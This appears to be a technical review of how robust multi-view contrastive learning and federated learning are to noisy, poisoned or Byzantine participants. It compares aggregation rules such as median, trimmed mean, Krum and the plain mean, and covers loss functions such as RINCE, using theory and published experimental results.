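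Suppose the tide gauges use a separate coordinate of the embedding, the traffic meter can predict the tide with a correlation of 0.5, and the rain sensor cannot predict it at all. The traffic meter's embedding typically turns about 27 degrees away from the rain sensor's with two tide gauges, and about 63 degrees with eight. If the traffic meter and the rain sensor can predict the tide equally well, their embeddings turn together and remain perfectly aligned, but they agree mostly about the tide.

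### If the target is not the mean

All of this assumes squared distance, which the diffuser may not have used. Colosi and colleagues give Euclidean distance and cosine similarity as examples. The sum of unsquared Euclidean distances is smallest at the geometric median, which is less sensitive to distant points than the mean.

The mean and the geometric median can differ greatly. In the earlier 8 a.m. example, two broken sensors moved the mean from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, −0.05), but the geometric median of the same four embeddings is (0.8, 0.0), which is the traffic meter's embedding. If the diffuser used the geometric median, part of the robustness came from that rule, and how far such rules can be trusted is a separate question. Cosine distance gives a third target, the average direction after scaling every embedding to length 1.

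### A test with a mean target

Outside Osmotic Learning, CentroBind closely matches this model. Jeong, Namgung and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Anchors Aweigh! Sail for Optimal Unified Multi-Modal Representations* for data types such as text, images and sound. Each type has its own encoder, and training aligns every encoder with the mean of all the embeddings, using InfoNCE instead of squared distance.

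In one experiment, Jeong and colleagues generated four artificial data sources from a common hidden variable and made two or three of them very noisy. They then trained a classifier to sort the items into 50 classes, using either the embeddings of the best source alone or those of all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for encoders with pretraining. The weighted mean used the true quality of each source, which would be unknown in practice.

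| Target for alignment | Best source, 3 of 4 noisy | All sources, 3 of 4 noisy | Best source, 2 of 4 noisy | All sources, 2 of 4 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 29.6 | 56.6 | 25.6 | 53.7 |
| Plain mean | 36.3 | 61.8 | 33.6 | 56.3 |
| Weighted mean | 34.2 | 60.9 | 33.8 | 57.4 |
| Median of each coordinate | 36.3 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 58.2 |

Aligning the encoders with a mostly noisy mean did not damage the best encoder, and knowing which sources were noisy helped little or not at all. Jeong and colleagues suspect that the choice of target matters little as long as all the encoders end up well trained. One would expect this if noise shortens the target without changing its direction.

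This experiment was an easier test than the one with Osmotic Learning for two reasons. The noisy sources still carried some information, since a classifier that used one of them alone got 11.5% right, compared with about 2% for guessing if the classes were equally common. Training also used altered copies of each source's own data, so some of the improvement over no alignment may come from this extra training rather than from the other sources.

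### Shared parameters give noise a way in

In the model, protection from noise depends on each participant having its own encoder. A participant that sends noise can affect the others only through the target, and the others ignore the part of the target they cannot predict. If participants share some parameters, the noisy participant's errors change those parameters directly.

Before Osmotic Learning, *Investigating and Mitigating the Side Effects of Noisy Views for Self-Supervised Clustering* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in multi-view clustering, where an algorithm groups unlabelled items using several descriptions, or views, of each item. Many such methods pass all the views through a common network and train them towards one set of groups. A noisy view never fits those groups well, so its loss stays large while the others' losses shrink, and it dominates the updates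 to the common network. Xu and colleagues derive an upper bound on accuracy that depends on the worst-fitting view. They call the effect the noisy-view drawback.

The researchers added a view of pure random noise to four standard datasets to measure its effect. Their baseline, a method that uses only the best single view, grouped 92.6% of items correctly on the BDGP dataset. Four of nine existing multi-view methods did worse than this baseline without the noise view, and seven did worse with it. On a set of handwritten digits, the accuracy of one method, CPSPAN, fell from 84.8% to 11.8%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

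Their method, MVCAN, gives each view its own parameters and lets each view number its groups differently. It fell only from 98.4% to 98.0% on BDGP and from 99.5% to 99.0% on the digits. On a fourth dataset, Amazon, it fell from 82.6% to 72.8%, so separate parameters don't fully solve the problem.

When Xu and colleagues made the views share parameters again, accuracy on the noisy digits dropped from 99.0% to 61.1%. Sharing also lowered accuracy without the added noise, from 99.5% to 84.0%, so noise explains only part of the drop. On BDGP, sharing lowered accuracy by 32 points even without the noise view, perhaps because one of the original views is poor, and by 38 points with it.

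Osmotic Learning mostly avoids this problem, since its participants train their own models. However, in its formal definition, every encoder ends with a projection function "common to all agents". If that means shared weights and not just a shared output format, noise could directly affect the other participants' encoders.

### False matches and the contrastive loss

Squared distance to a mean weights every hour equally, but InfoNCE pulls hardest on the matched pairs that look least alike. This emphasis speeds up learning when all matches are genuine, because the model learns most from difficult pairs. When some matches are false, as with scrambled timestamps, the false ones are the most difficult, so InfoNCE pulls hardest on them.

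Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views*, address this with an adjustable loss called RINCE. If $s^+$ is the score of the supposed match and $s_i^-$ are the scores of the wrong candidates, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{e^{q s^+}}{q} + \frac{\big(\lambda\,(e^{s^+} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-})\big)^q}{q}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the wrong candidates and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in Osmotic Learning. As $q$ approaches 0, training with RINCE becomes equivalent to training with InfoNCE. At $q=1$, the loss pulls hardest on pairs that already match well, which is the opposite of InfoNCE.

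With one wrong candidate scored at 0, the pull on a supposed match under InfoNCE is 0.73 if the match scores −1 and 0.27 if it scores 1. Under RINCE with $q=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the pull is 0.18 and 1.36, respectively. A low-scoring false match therefore loses most of its influence under RINCE, without anyone having to identify it.

A genuine but difficult match, such as one from an honest participant with unusual data, also has a low score. At the start of training, even ordinary matches have low scores. For these reasons, Chuang and colleagues generally recommend values of $q$ between 0.1 and 0.5. In their video experiments, they started $q$ at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 0.4.

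Chuang and colleagues also prove that, for $q=1$, if a fraction $\eta$ of the matches consists of independent, unrelated pairs, minimising RINCE still maximises a lower bound on the true dependence between the two sides, scaled down by $1-\eta$. This scaling resembles the factor $k/(k+m)$ in the model above. In both cases, independent noise weakens the signal but does not replace it with a different one. The proof does not cover false matches that follow a pattern, which they leave for future work.

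Experiments on small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) show a moderate benefit from RINCE. In one test, 40% of the images were cropped so severely that the two versions of an image often had nothing in common. Accuracy with InfoNCE fell from 91.1% to 87.3%, while RINCE with $q=1$ reached 89.0%. In another, images were matched by label, and 40% of the labels were swapped for similar ones, such as cat for dog. InfoNCE fell from 93.4% to 87.1%, while RINCE reached 91.6%. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with no added noise, RINCE improved two existing methods by 0.7 and 0.4 points.

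InfoNCE itself lost only four to six points when a large share of the matches were false, which again suggests that unsystematic noise is fairly mild. But on internet videos, where the sound often has nothing to do with the picture, accuracy with InfoNCE levelled off and then declined after about 150 epochs, while RINCE kept improving. Chuang and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on false matches, and a long run of Osmotic Learning would face the same risk of memorisation.

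### What newer methods add

RINCE deals with noise in individual pairs, while MVCAN deals with noise that affects a whole view. More recent work considers sensors whose reliability varies over time. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Robust Multi-View Clustering for Heterogeneous Observation Noise*, blended random noise of varying strength into 10%, 30% or 50% of the items in five datasets and compared eight methods.

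MVCAN did badly. On a dataset of handwritten digits from two sources, it scored 56.3%, 49.9% and 47.0% at the three noise levels. On ALOI, a collection of object photographs, its score fell from 40.8% to 6.0%. A likely reason is that MVCAN assigns each view a single weight, which cannot reflect changes in a sensor's reliability over time.

QARMVC, the method Wu and colleagues propose, gives every item in every view its own weight. It trains a network to compress and rebuild the items, measures the error for each one, and rescales the errors within each view from 0 for the best item to 1 for the worst. An item with rescaled error $C$ gets quality $(1-C)^2$, and the shared target is a mean weighted by quality. On the digits, accuracy stayed at 96.5%, 94.7% and 93.7%, but on ALOI it still fell from 49.1% to 23.1%.

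In the model above, if a group has two informative participants with quality weights of 1 and two noise participants with quality weights of 0.25, the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean rises from 2 to 32. In practice, the gain over equal treatment was smaller. At 50% noise, replacing only the weighted contrastive loss with an ordinary one reduced accuracy on the digits from 93.7% to 88.2%. On real indoor images with no added noise, QARMVC scored 18.2% with its quality weights and 17.7% with constant ones.

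The rescaling also makes entirely uninformative participants harder to detect. Because each view's errors are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a sensor that is always broken still has some hours that count as excellent. A tide gauge would be even harder to detect, since its regular readings are easy to reconstruct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well for structured noise.

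Wu and colleagues' comparison also includes *RAC-DMVC* (2025), which weights its contrastive loss by the estimated reliability of the data. In that paper's own tests at 50% noise, this loss did better than two ordinary contrastive losses. But under Wu and colleagues' mixture of weak and strong noise, the method fell from 78.4% to 51.0% on the digits as the noisy share rose from 10% to 50%. Results in this field seem to depend heavily on the kind of noise tested.

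Another approach corrects bad data instead of giving it less weight. In *Automatically Identify and Rectify*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) confirm on two datasets that noisy multi-view data can give worse results than one clean view. Their method estimates the probability that each item is clean and, for doubtful items, replaces much of the prediction with that of the first view, which it assumes is clean. A coordinator could do something similar if one participant were already known to be reliable, but the diffuser in Osmotic Learning has no such information.

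Yang and colleagues also prove that a representation trained to match another version of an item discards noise under certain conditions. The proof requires the item to contain a certain amount of noise that its match lacks. Like the best-response argument, it does not show that noise shared by both sides is discarded.

### What makes a participant informative?

In the model, a participant is informative if it sends the same signal as others. Whether that signal is useful depends on the task. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, argue that two views should share everything the task needs and nothing else. Sharing less leaves useful information out of the representation, while sharing more adds irrelevant detail that can make it less reliable on new data.

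One experiment varied the distance between two patches taken from the same photograph. Patches close together share texture and lighting as well as content, while patches far apart may share almost nothing. Accuracy on two image classification tasks rose with distance, peaked at an offset of 128 pixels, and then fell. So the participant most similar to the others is not always the most useful partner. For example, a second rain gauge next to the first would align with it almost perfectly but add very little information.

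Alignment can discard information that only one participant has. Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?*, treat alignment as a regression problem, much like the model above, and study two linear encoders that each have their own task. They prove that if the second data type contains little information about the first task, the first encoder cannot both align perfectly and do its own task as well as possible. In experiments with artificial images that shared a shape but differed in colour and texture, stronger alignment was associated with worse predictions, although the decline was insignificant when the weight on alignment was small.

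On real satellite data, however, Thoreau and colleagues found that radar and optical images of forests could be aligned without affecting how accurately the model identified tree species in the training data. Accuracy was about 20 points higher with optical images alone than with radar alone. They suggest that the radar encoder simply learned to imitate the optical one, so the weaker participant may have adapted to the stronger one without making it worse.

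*Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that, in 100 simulated scenarios for each of three datasets, representations were less well aligned when they kept more information that the other data type lacked. In *To Align or Not to Align*, Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025) varied the strength of alignment and found that the best setting depends on how much information the data types share. This means that no single value of $\lambda$ in Osmotic Learning can suit every group. A value that works for two closely related roads would erase too much information from two loosely related ones.

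Shared information can also be useless to everyone. If the voltage of a shared power supply slightly distorts the readings of both the rain sensor and the traffic meter, alignment would preserve information about the voltage as well as the link between rain and traffic.

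## Does a robust averaging rule do better than a plain average?

A robust rule is necessary when a participant can send any message. If the worst a participant can do is train on bad data, a plain average is sometimes better, especially when the honest participants' data differ a lot.

A single participant that knows the other messages can set a plain mean to any value it wants. Suppose ten participants each send a number, and the nine honest numbers add up to 12.6. If the tenth participant wants the mean to be −100, it sends −1,012.6. In general it sends $nv - S$, where $n$ is the number of participants, $v$ is the mean it wants and $S$ is the sum of the other messages. It can do this for every coordinate of a gradient at once. A participant that can't see the other messages has less control, but it can still ruin the result by sending a large enough number.

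### Five robust rules

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of bad participants the server is meant to tolerate.

The geometric median, mentioned earlier as a possible target for Osmotic Learning, minimises the total distance to whole messages. Krum selects the single message with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest others.

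Centred clipping keeps every message but limits its length. It starts from a reference point $v$, such as the previous round's result, and computes

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \text{clip}(x_i - v,\ \tau)$$

where "clip" shortens any vector longer than $\tau$ to length $\tau$. No participant can contribute a shift of more than $\tau/n$.

The table shows what these rules return when seven participants, two of them bad, each send one number. The honest messages average 1.4 in every row, so a perfect rule would return 1.4. Centred clipping starts from 1 with $\tau = 1$. The geometric median has no column because it equals the ordinary median for single numbers.

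| Honest messages | Bad messages | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 | 50, 50 | 15.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.57 |
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 | 1.9, 1.9 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.54 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

In the first row, every robust rule stays close to 1.4, while the mean is too far off to be useful. In the second row, the bad participants copy the largest honest value. Krum returns 1.9 because three identical messages form a tight cluster. The mean is slightly closer to the truth than the trimmed mean.

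In the third row, four honest participants agree, and the fifth has data that nobody else has, like the hospital in the polluted area. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all ignore the fifth participant, and the plain mean gives the best answer in the row.

### What can a robust rule guarantee?

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the standard that much of the later work uses. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any messages $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ participants,

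$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over $S$. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which one is the honest one. In words, the squared error can be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest messages. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, but the permitted error always grows with honest disagreement.

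With $q = f/(n-2f)$ and constant factors left out, Allouah and colleagues derive these values:

| Rule | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $q(1+q)$ |
| Krum | $1+q$ |
| Geometric median, coordinate-wise median | $(1+q)^2$ |
| Best possible | $q$ |

As the share of bad participants approaches zero, so do $q$ and the trimmed mean's $\kappa$, but the other rules' $\kappa$ stays around 1. Even with no bad participants, the median of unequal messages usually differs from their mean, and Krum returns only one participant's message.

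The "best possible" row follows from the earlier example with seven reports of A and three of B. If the seven reports of A are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the rule must return A. But if the three reports of B are honest, the honest average lies 3/7 of the way from A to B, as before. Taking the distance from A to B as 1, the squared error is 9/49 and the honest variance is 12/49, so $\kappa$ must be at least 3/4, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=10$ and $f=3$.

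Now suppose five participants report A and five report B. The honest five agree perfectly, whichever group they are, so the definition allows no error. The rule can be right in only one of the two cases, however large $\kappa$ is. The one-half limit is that a rule that uses only the messages cannot guarantee anything once half of the participants are bad. The few methods that tolerate a bad majority need extra information, such as trusted data.

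The two noise participants in the Osmotic Learning experiment made up half of the group. Its result doesn't contradict the limit, because the limit concerns the worst possible messages, and random numbers are far from the worst.

These guarantees also allow some results that look like plain failures. In the third row of the table above, the median's squared error is 1.96 and the honest variance is 7.84, a ratio of 0.25. No rule can guarantee a $\kappa$ below 2/3 when two of seven participants are bad, so the median easily meets the standard even though it ignores the fifth participant.

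In training, the error in each round carries over to the final model. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule reaches a point where the squared gradient norm of the honest loss is at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$, plus a term that vanishes as the number of rounds grows. As before, $\zeta^2$ bounds the disagreement among honest participants, and the unavoidable error is of order $(f/n)\zeta^2$.

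The two remaining ways to improve the result are to reduce $\kappa$ and to make the honest messages more alike. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) try the second in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* by applying a robust rule only to a shared encoder.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Allouah and colleagues reduce $\kappa$ with a step they call nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each message with the average of the $n-f$ messages nearest to it, including the message itself.

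In the first row of the example, the five messages nearest to each honest message are the five honest ones, so mixing changes every honest message to 1.4. It changes the two bad messages to about 21. The median and the trimmed mean of the mixed messages are both exactly 1.4.

In the third row, mixing doesn't help. The six zeros remain zeros and the 7 becomes 1.4, so the median is still 0.

If a rule has robustness $\kappa$, its robustness after mixing is at most $\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)$. This has the best possible order for any of the rules above, provided the bad participants are clearly fewer than half. But the constant is large. With four bad participants out of 17, the bound is about $2.5(\kappa+1)$, which is worse than $\kappa$. With one out of 100, it is about $0.08(\kappa+1)$. Mixing also has to compare every pair of messages, so the computation grows with the square of the number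 of participants.

For 17 participants, the measured gains are much more convincing than the bound. Allouah and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) with four of the 17 participants Byzantine, and split the data so that most participants held only a few of the ten digits. They tried five attacks, including label flipping, and also tested bucketing, an older method that averages random groups of messages before applying the rule. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

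| Rule | Alone, worst attack | With bucketing, worst attack | With mixing, worst attack | Alone, flipped labels | With mixing, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 | 12.8 | 93.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 | 93.9 | 94.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 | 33.3 | 93.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 | 36.9 | 94.8 |

Training without any attack reached 98.0% accuracy. These figures are the best at any point in 800 training steps, so the final models may have been somewhat worse.

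The columns for flipped labels are the most relevant to participants that mean no harm. Three of the four rules, when used on their own, scored below 40% against attackers that only trained on wrong labels. The comparison doesn't include a plain mean under the same attack, so we can't tell whether those three rules were better than no defence.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) extends nearest-neighbour mixing to a broader family of "robust mixing" steps, one of which has a better guarantee. It also gives a new analysis of the Huber estimator as an aggregator. This estimator treats nearby messages as the mean does and distant ones as the geometric median does.

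### The case for the plain mean

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Jie Peng, Weiyu Li, Stefan Vlaski and Qing Ling, *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) provides the missing comparison. Its bad participants have wrong labels but otherwise follow the protocol.

The contamination proportion is $\delta = f/n$. The heterogeneity $\xi$ is the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and the honest average. It is a maximum, unlike $\zeta$, which bounds an average. The disturbance $A$ is the largest distance between a poisoned participant's gradient and the honest average.

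The argument for the mean is short. If $\bar{g}$ is the honest average, the plain mean misses it by

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{bad}} (g_j - \bar{g})$$

Each term has length at most $A$ and there are $f$ of them, so the error is at most $\delta A$. In the third row of the example, the bad messages are 1.4 away from the honest average, and the mean is off by exactly 2/7 of that, or 0.4.

A robust rule's error depends on $\xi$ instead. It is at most $\rho\xi$, where $\rho$ is a constant that depends on the rule, and the paper proves that $\rho$ is at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1. If $A = \xi$ and 30% of the participants are bad ($\delta = 0.3$), the mean's error is at most $0.3\xi$, while no robust rule of this kind can guarantee an error below $0.75\xi$.

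The next table gives the errors after long training, measured as the squared gradient of the honest loss, when $A$ is of the same order as $\xi$. The last two columns are in units of $\xi^2$ and ignore constant factors. FABA drops the message farthest from the current average, does this $f$ times, and averages the rest.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% bad | 30% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |
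| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Lower bound for any rule that ignores identities | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.010 | 0.09 |

The mean is order-optimal, meaning it matches the lower bound at every contamination level. At 10% contamination, the trimmed mean and FABA are not far behind, and the constants could easily change the ranking. The published table leaves out a factor in the trimmed mean's proof that can be as large as the number of honest participants. For centred clipping, the proof sets $\tau$ using the distance of the farthest honest message, which a real server doesn't know.

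This result depends on $A$ being no larger than the order of $\xi$. The paper shows why this is plausible for softmax regression, a simple classifier with one layer. The gradient from one record is the record's features multiplied by the gap between the correct answer and the predicted probabilities. The size of this gap is limited whether the label is right or wrong, so the gradient is never longer than twice the feature vector. If honest participants each hold records from a different class, their gradients also differ from one another by an amount of that order.

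"The same order" is a loose description here, because with ten classes, nine honest participants and features of equal length, the proofs would allow $A$ to be almost eight times $\xi$. In the experiments, however, the measured values of $A$ and $\xi$ were close when each participant held one class.

If honest participants have nearly identical data, $\xi$ is close to zero but $A$ is not. The general lower bound, which is of order $\delta^2\min(A^2, \xi^2)$, is then also close to zero, so the mean is far from optimal.

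### Ten participants, one with flipped labels

Peng and his co-authors compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping, FABA and LFighter, using ten participants, one of them poisoned. LFighter is a defence designed for flipped labels that clusters the gradients and discards the smaller, denser cluster. In one attack, the poisoned participant changed each label $b$ to $9-b$, so that a 2 became a 7. In the other, it used the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. The data were divided evenly at random (the i.i.d. split), moderately unevenly, or with one class per participant.

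For softmax regression on MNIST, the mean was clearly the worst rule on the i.i.d. split, where the other rules came close to the accuracy achieved without an attack. FABA and LFighter were best on the moderate split. With one class per participant, every rule lost accuracy, but the mean lost the least.

Small neural networks gave a similar result on the most uneven split of both MNIST and the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the mean was best and the trimmed mean failed. On the i.i.d. split, nearly all the rules did well, including the mean. When two or three of the ten participants were poisoned and each participant held one class, the mean was still generally best.

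A more detailed test on MNIST varied both how uneven the data was and the share of labels the poisoned participant flipped. A smaller $\beta$ means more uneven data. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent.

| $\beta$ | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
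| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

These results are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. At $\beta = 0.1$, already quite an uneven split, FABA and LFighter beat the mean by 11 points when the poisoned participant flipped all its labels. Even at $\beta = 0.03$, LFighter scored 94.0% against 83.1% for the mean. The mean did consistently better only at the most extreme split, or when the data were very uneven and the poisoned participant flipped at most 80% of its labels. Because there was one poisoned participant and a single figure per setting, the results may also depend partly on which digits that participant held.

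The rows without flipped labels are the stronger evidence against robust rules. At $\beta = 0.01$, the trimmed mean scored 14 points lower than the plain average even though nobody was misbehaving, because it kept discarding honest participants whose data were unusual. A server that expects misbehavior only rarely would take this loss all the time.

Boudou and colleagues identify another drawback in SMEA, a robust rule that averages the $n-f$ gradients that vary least among themselves. Changing one record can reverse the model's update. Suppose three participants have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99, and $f=1$. SMEA averages the closest pair, 0 and 0.99, and the model moves one way. If one changed record shifts the first gradient from 0 to −0.01, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the model moves the other way. The same change would barely affect a plain mean. Boudou and colleagues prove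 that this instability is unavoidable for SMEA in the worst case, even under data poisoning. It is an open question whether another robust rule could avoid it.

### Why do two proofs of optimality disagree?

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that Byzantine-robust training with a trimmed mean and momentum is already optimal against poisoned data. This seems to contradict the result for the mean because the two papers make different assumptions about how bad the data can be.

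Farhadkhani and colleagues allow the poisoned data to be arbitrary. Someone who can choose the features as well as the labels can make the features arbitrarily large, so $A$ is unbounded and the plain mean has no guarantee. If only the labels are wrong, $A$ is bounded.

The two error formulas, one of order $\delta\zeta^2$ and the other of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, agree in the hardest case, where a share of about $\delta$ of the honest participants sits at distance $\xi$ from the rest. The average squared disagreement $\zeta^2$ is then roughly $\delta\xi^2$, so the first formula also gives $\delta^2\xi^2$.

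In practice, then, it matters how large $A$ can get. A server could reduce this uncertainty by limiting the length of every message, which is essentially what centred clipping does. But if the limit is too low, it also shortens the messages of honest participants with unusual data.

### Without a central server

In a network without a server, each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier result to this setting, where the case for the mean is stronger.

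The error of a robust rule now depends on the local contamination rate $\delta_{\max}$, the largest share of poisoned participants that any honest participant has among itself and its neighbours. When $A$ is of the order of $\xi$, the best rules in the class the paper studies have an error of order $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$. The weighted mean has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2$, where $\delta$ is the share of poisoned participants in the whole network, provided the weights give every participant the same total influence. With such weights, the average model across the network changes just as it would if a server averaged everyone's gradients, whatever the shape of the network.

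Robust rules also need the honest participants to stay well connected to each other. Suppose ten participants are connected in a line and one in the middle has flipped labels. A rule that ignores that participant also cuts the line in two, so neither half can learn about classes that only the other half holds.

Peng and colleagues tested three networks of ten participants, again with one poisoned:

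- In the "two-castle" network, which is densely connected, $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/9 and $\delta$ is 1/10, so theory predicts only a small advantage for the mean. With one class per participant on MNIST, it was among the best rules but not clearly ahead.
- In the line, with the same split, most of the robust rules lost a great deal of accuracy and the weighted mean did best. With i.i.d. data, all the rules did well, since each participant could learn enough from its own data.
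- In the "fan", the honest participants form a line and $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/3. Robust rules did better on i.i.d. data, and the weighted mean did best when the classes were separate.

They found much the same pattern with a larger network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

None of this applies to a Byzantine participant, which can send any model it likes. In the fan, such a participant could take control of every neighbour that uses a weighted mean.

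### What about participants with random data?

A participant with random data follows the protocol, but both its features and its labels are wrong. None of these experiments includes such a participant, so its effect has to be worked out from the proofs.

The bound on the mean's error carries over quite well. It requires limits on $A$ and on how much a participant's gradients vary from record to record. In softmax regression, both limits follow from the length of the feature vectors, whether or not the features are informative. An MNIST image with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 has a length of about 9. An image of uniform random pixels has a length of about 16, and one with pixels from a standard normal distribution has a length of about 28. The random participant could therefore do more damage than one with flipped labels, but only by a limited factor.

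In practice, a participant with random features may well send something close to zero, because the gradients from different records largely cancel if the features average zero and the labels are random too. Adding two zeros to the honest messages 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.9 reduces the mean from 1.4 to 1.0. The plain mean shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, so training continues in the right direction at 5/7 of the speed, much as it does with free-riders. The median and the trimmed mean both give 1.2, which is closer to 1.4, but they can distort the direction because they shrink some coordinates more than others.

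The bound of $\delta A$ also assumes that the bad participants' errors all point in the same direction. If their errors are independent and average zero, the typical combined error is about $A\sqrt{f}/n$. With four bad participants out of ten, that is $0.2A$ instead of $0.4A$. Several participants with the same unrelated data, like the tide gauges, could still produce the full $\delta A$.

The claim that the mean is optimal does not carry over from flipped labels to random data. With flipped labels, the same features determine both $A$ and $\xi$, so the two are similar when honest data differ strongly. With random data, $A$ depends on the noise and $\xi$ on the honest participants, so the two are unrelated. If several hospitals have similar patients and one sends noise, a robust rule should do better than the mean, as it did for softmax regression on the i.i.d. split.

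The limit on $A$ is also less certain to hold in deep networks, because the length of a gradient there depends on the weights of every layer as well as on the features. Peng and his co-authors measured $A$ for neural networks and found it bounded, but their poisoned participants had clean images. Even in a simple model, a sensor whose readings are a million times too large because they are in the wrong units can be almost as disruptive as a Byzantine participant.

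Checking the range of the inputs would deal with the faulty sensor. For participants that the server doesn't trust, Boudou and colleagues suggest a stricter check using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a participant prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. A participant could prove that its inputs lie within an agreed range and that its updates come from a dataset it committed to at the start. It could still commit to useless data, so Boudou and colleagues also recommend a robust learning method. But in a simple model, the proofs would prevent it from sending an arbitrarily large message, and the risk of such messages is the main reason to avoid a plain mean.

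## Does it matter whether participants send parameters, predictions or embeddings?

The format matters because it determines how large the values in a bad message can be. Parameters and gradients can be arbitrarily large. A prediction consists of probabilities that add up to 1, so a participant can shift an average of predictions by only a limited amount. Embeddings can also be arbitrarily large unless the system rescales or clips them. In some systems, participants keep sending embeddings after training, so a participant that trained honestly can still do harm later.

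| What participants send | Limit on one message | How the server combines messages | Needed after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters or gradients | None | Average | No |
| Predictions on public data | Probabilities add up to 1 | Average, which then serves as training data | No |
| Embeddings, as in Osmotic Learning | None unless rescaled or clipped | Mean or another central point | No |
| Embeddings of a vertical split | None unless rescaled or clipped | Joined end to end as input to another model | Yes |
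| Answers from separately trained models | Probabilities add up to 1 | Average or a trained combination | Yes |

### Predictions on public data

Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta (2024), in *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning*, compared FedAvg with a method they call FedDistill. In both methods, participants train the server's model on private data. FedAvg participants then return the new parameters, while FedDistill participants return the model's class probabilities for each image in a public unlabelled set. The FedDistill server averages these predictions and trains its own model to reproduce them, a technique called distillation.

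If a fraction $\delta$ of the participants is bad, the average prediction for an image is

$$\bar{Y} = (1-\delta)\,\bar{Y}_H + \delta\,\bar{Y}_B$$

where $\bar{Y}_H$ and $\bar{Y}_B$ are the average honest and bad predictions. Suppose the honest participants give an image probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship, and the bad ones all answer ship with certainty. With 30% bad participants, the average is (0.49, 0.14, 0.37) and cat still wins. With 45%, it is (0.385, 0.11, 0.505) and ship wins. In general, the bad participants can make a chosen class win if its honest probability is less than $\delta/(1-\delta)$ below that of the top class. That gap is 0.11 when 10% are bad and 0.82 when 45% are.

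Bad predictions affect the server's model only through the gradients of its training. Roux and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most

$$C\,\delta\,\|\bar{Y}_H - \bar{Y}_B\| \le \sqrt{2}\,C\,\delta$$

because $\sqrt{2}$ is the distance between two completely certain predictions of different classes. This is the bound of $\delta A$ from the case for the plain mean, with $A = \sqrt{2}\,C$, except that the format now guarantees a limit whatever data a participant holds. The limit may still be loose, since $C$ depends on the public images and the server's current weights, and could be large in a deep network.

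In the experiments, 20 participants trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, over ten rounds on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. FedAvg collapsed when two of the 20 sent Gaussian noise as their parameters. FedDistill's accuracy fell only from 80.2% to 76.9% when nine of the 20 (45%) gave random labels.

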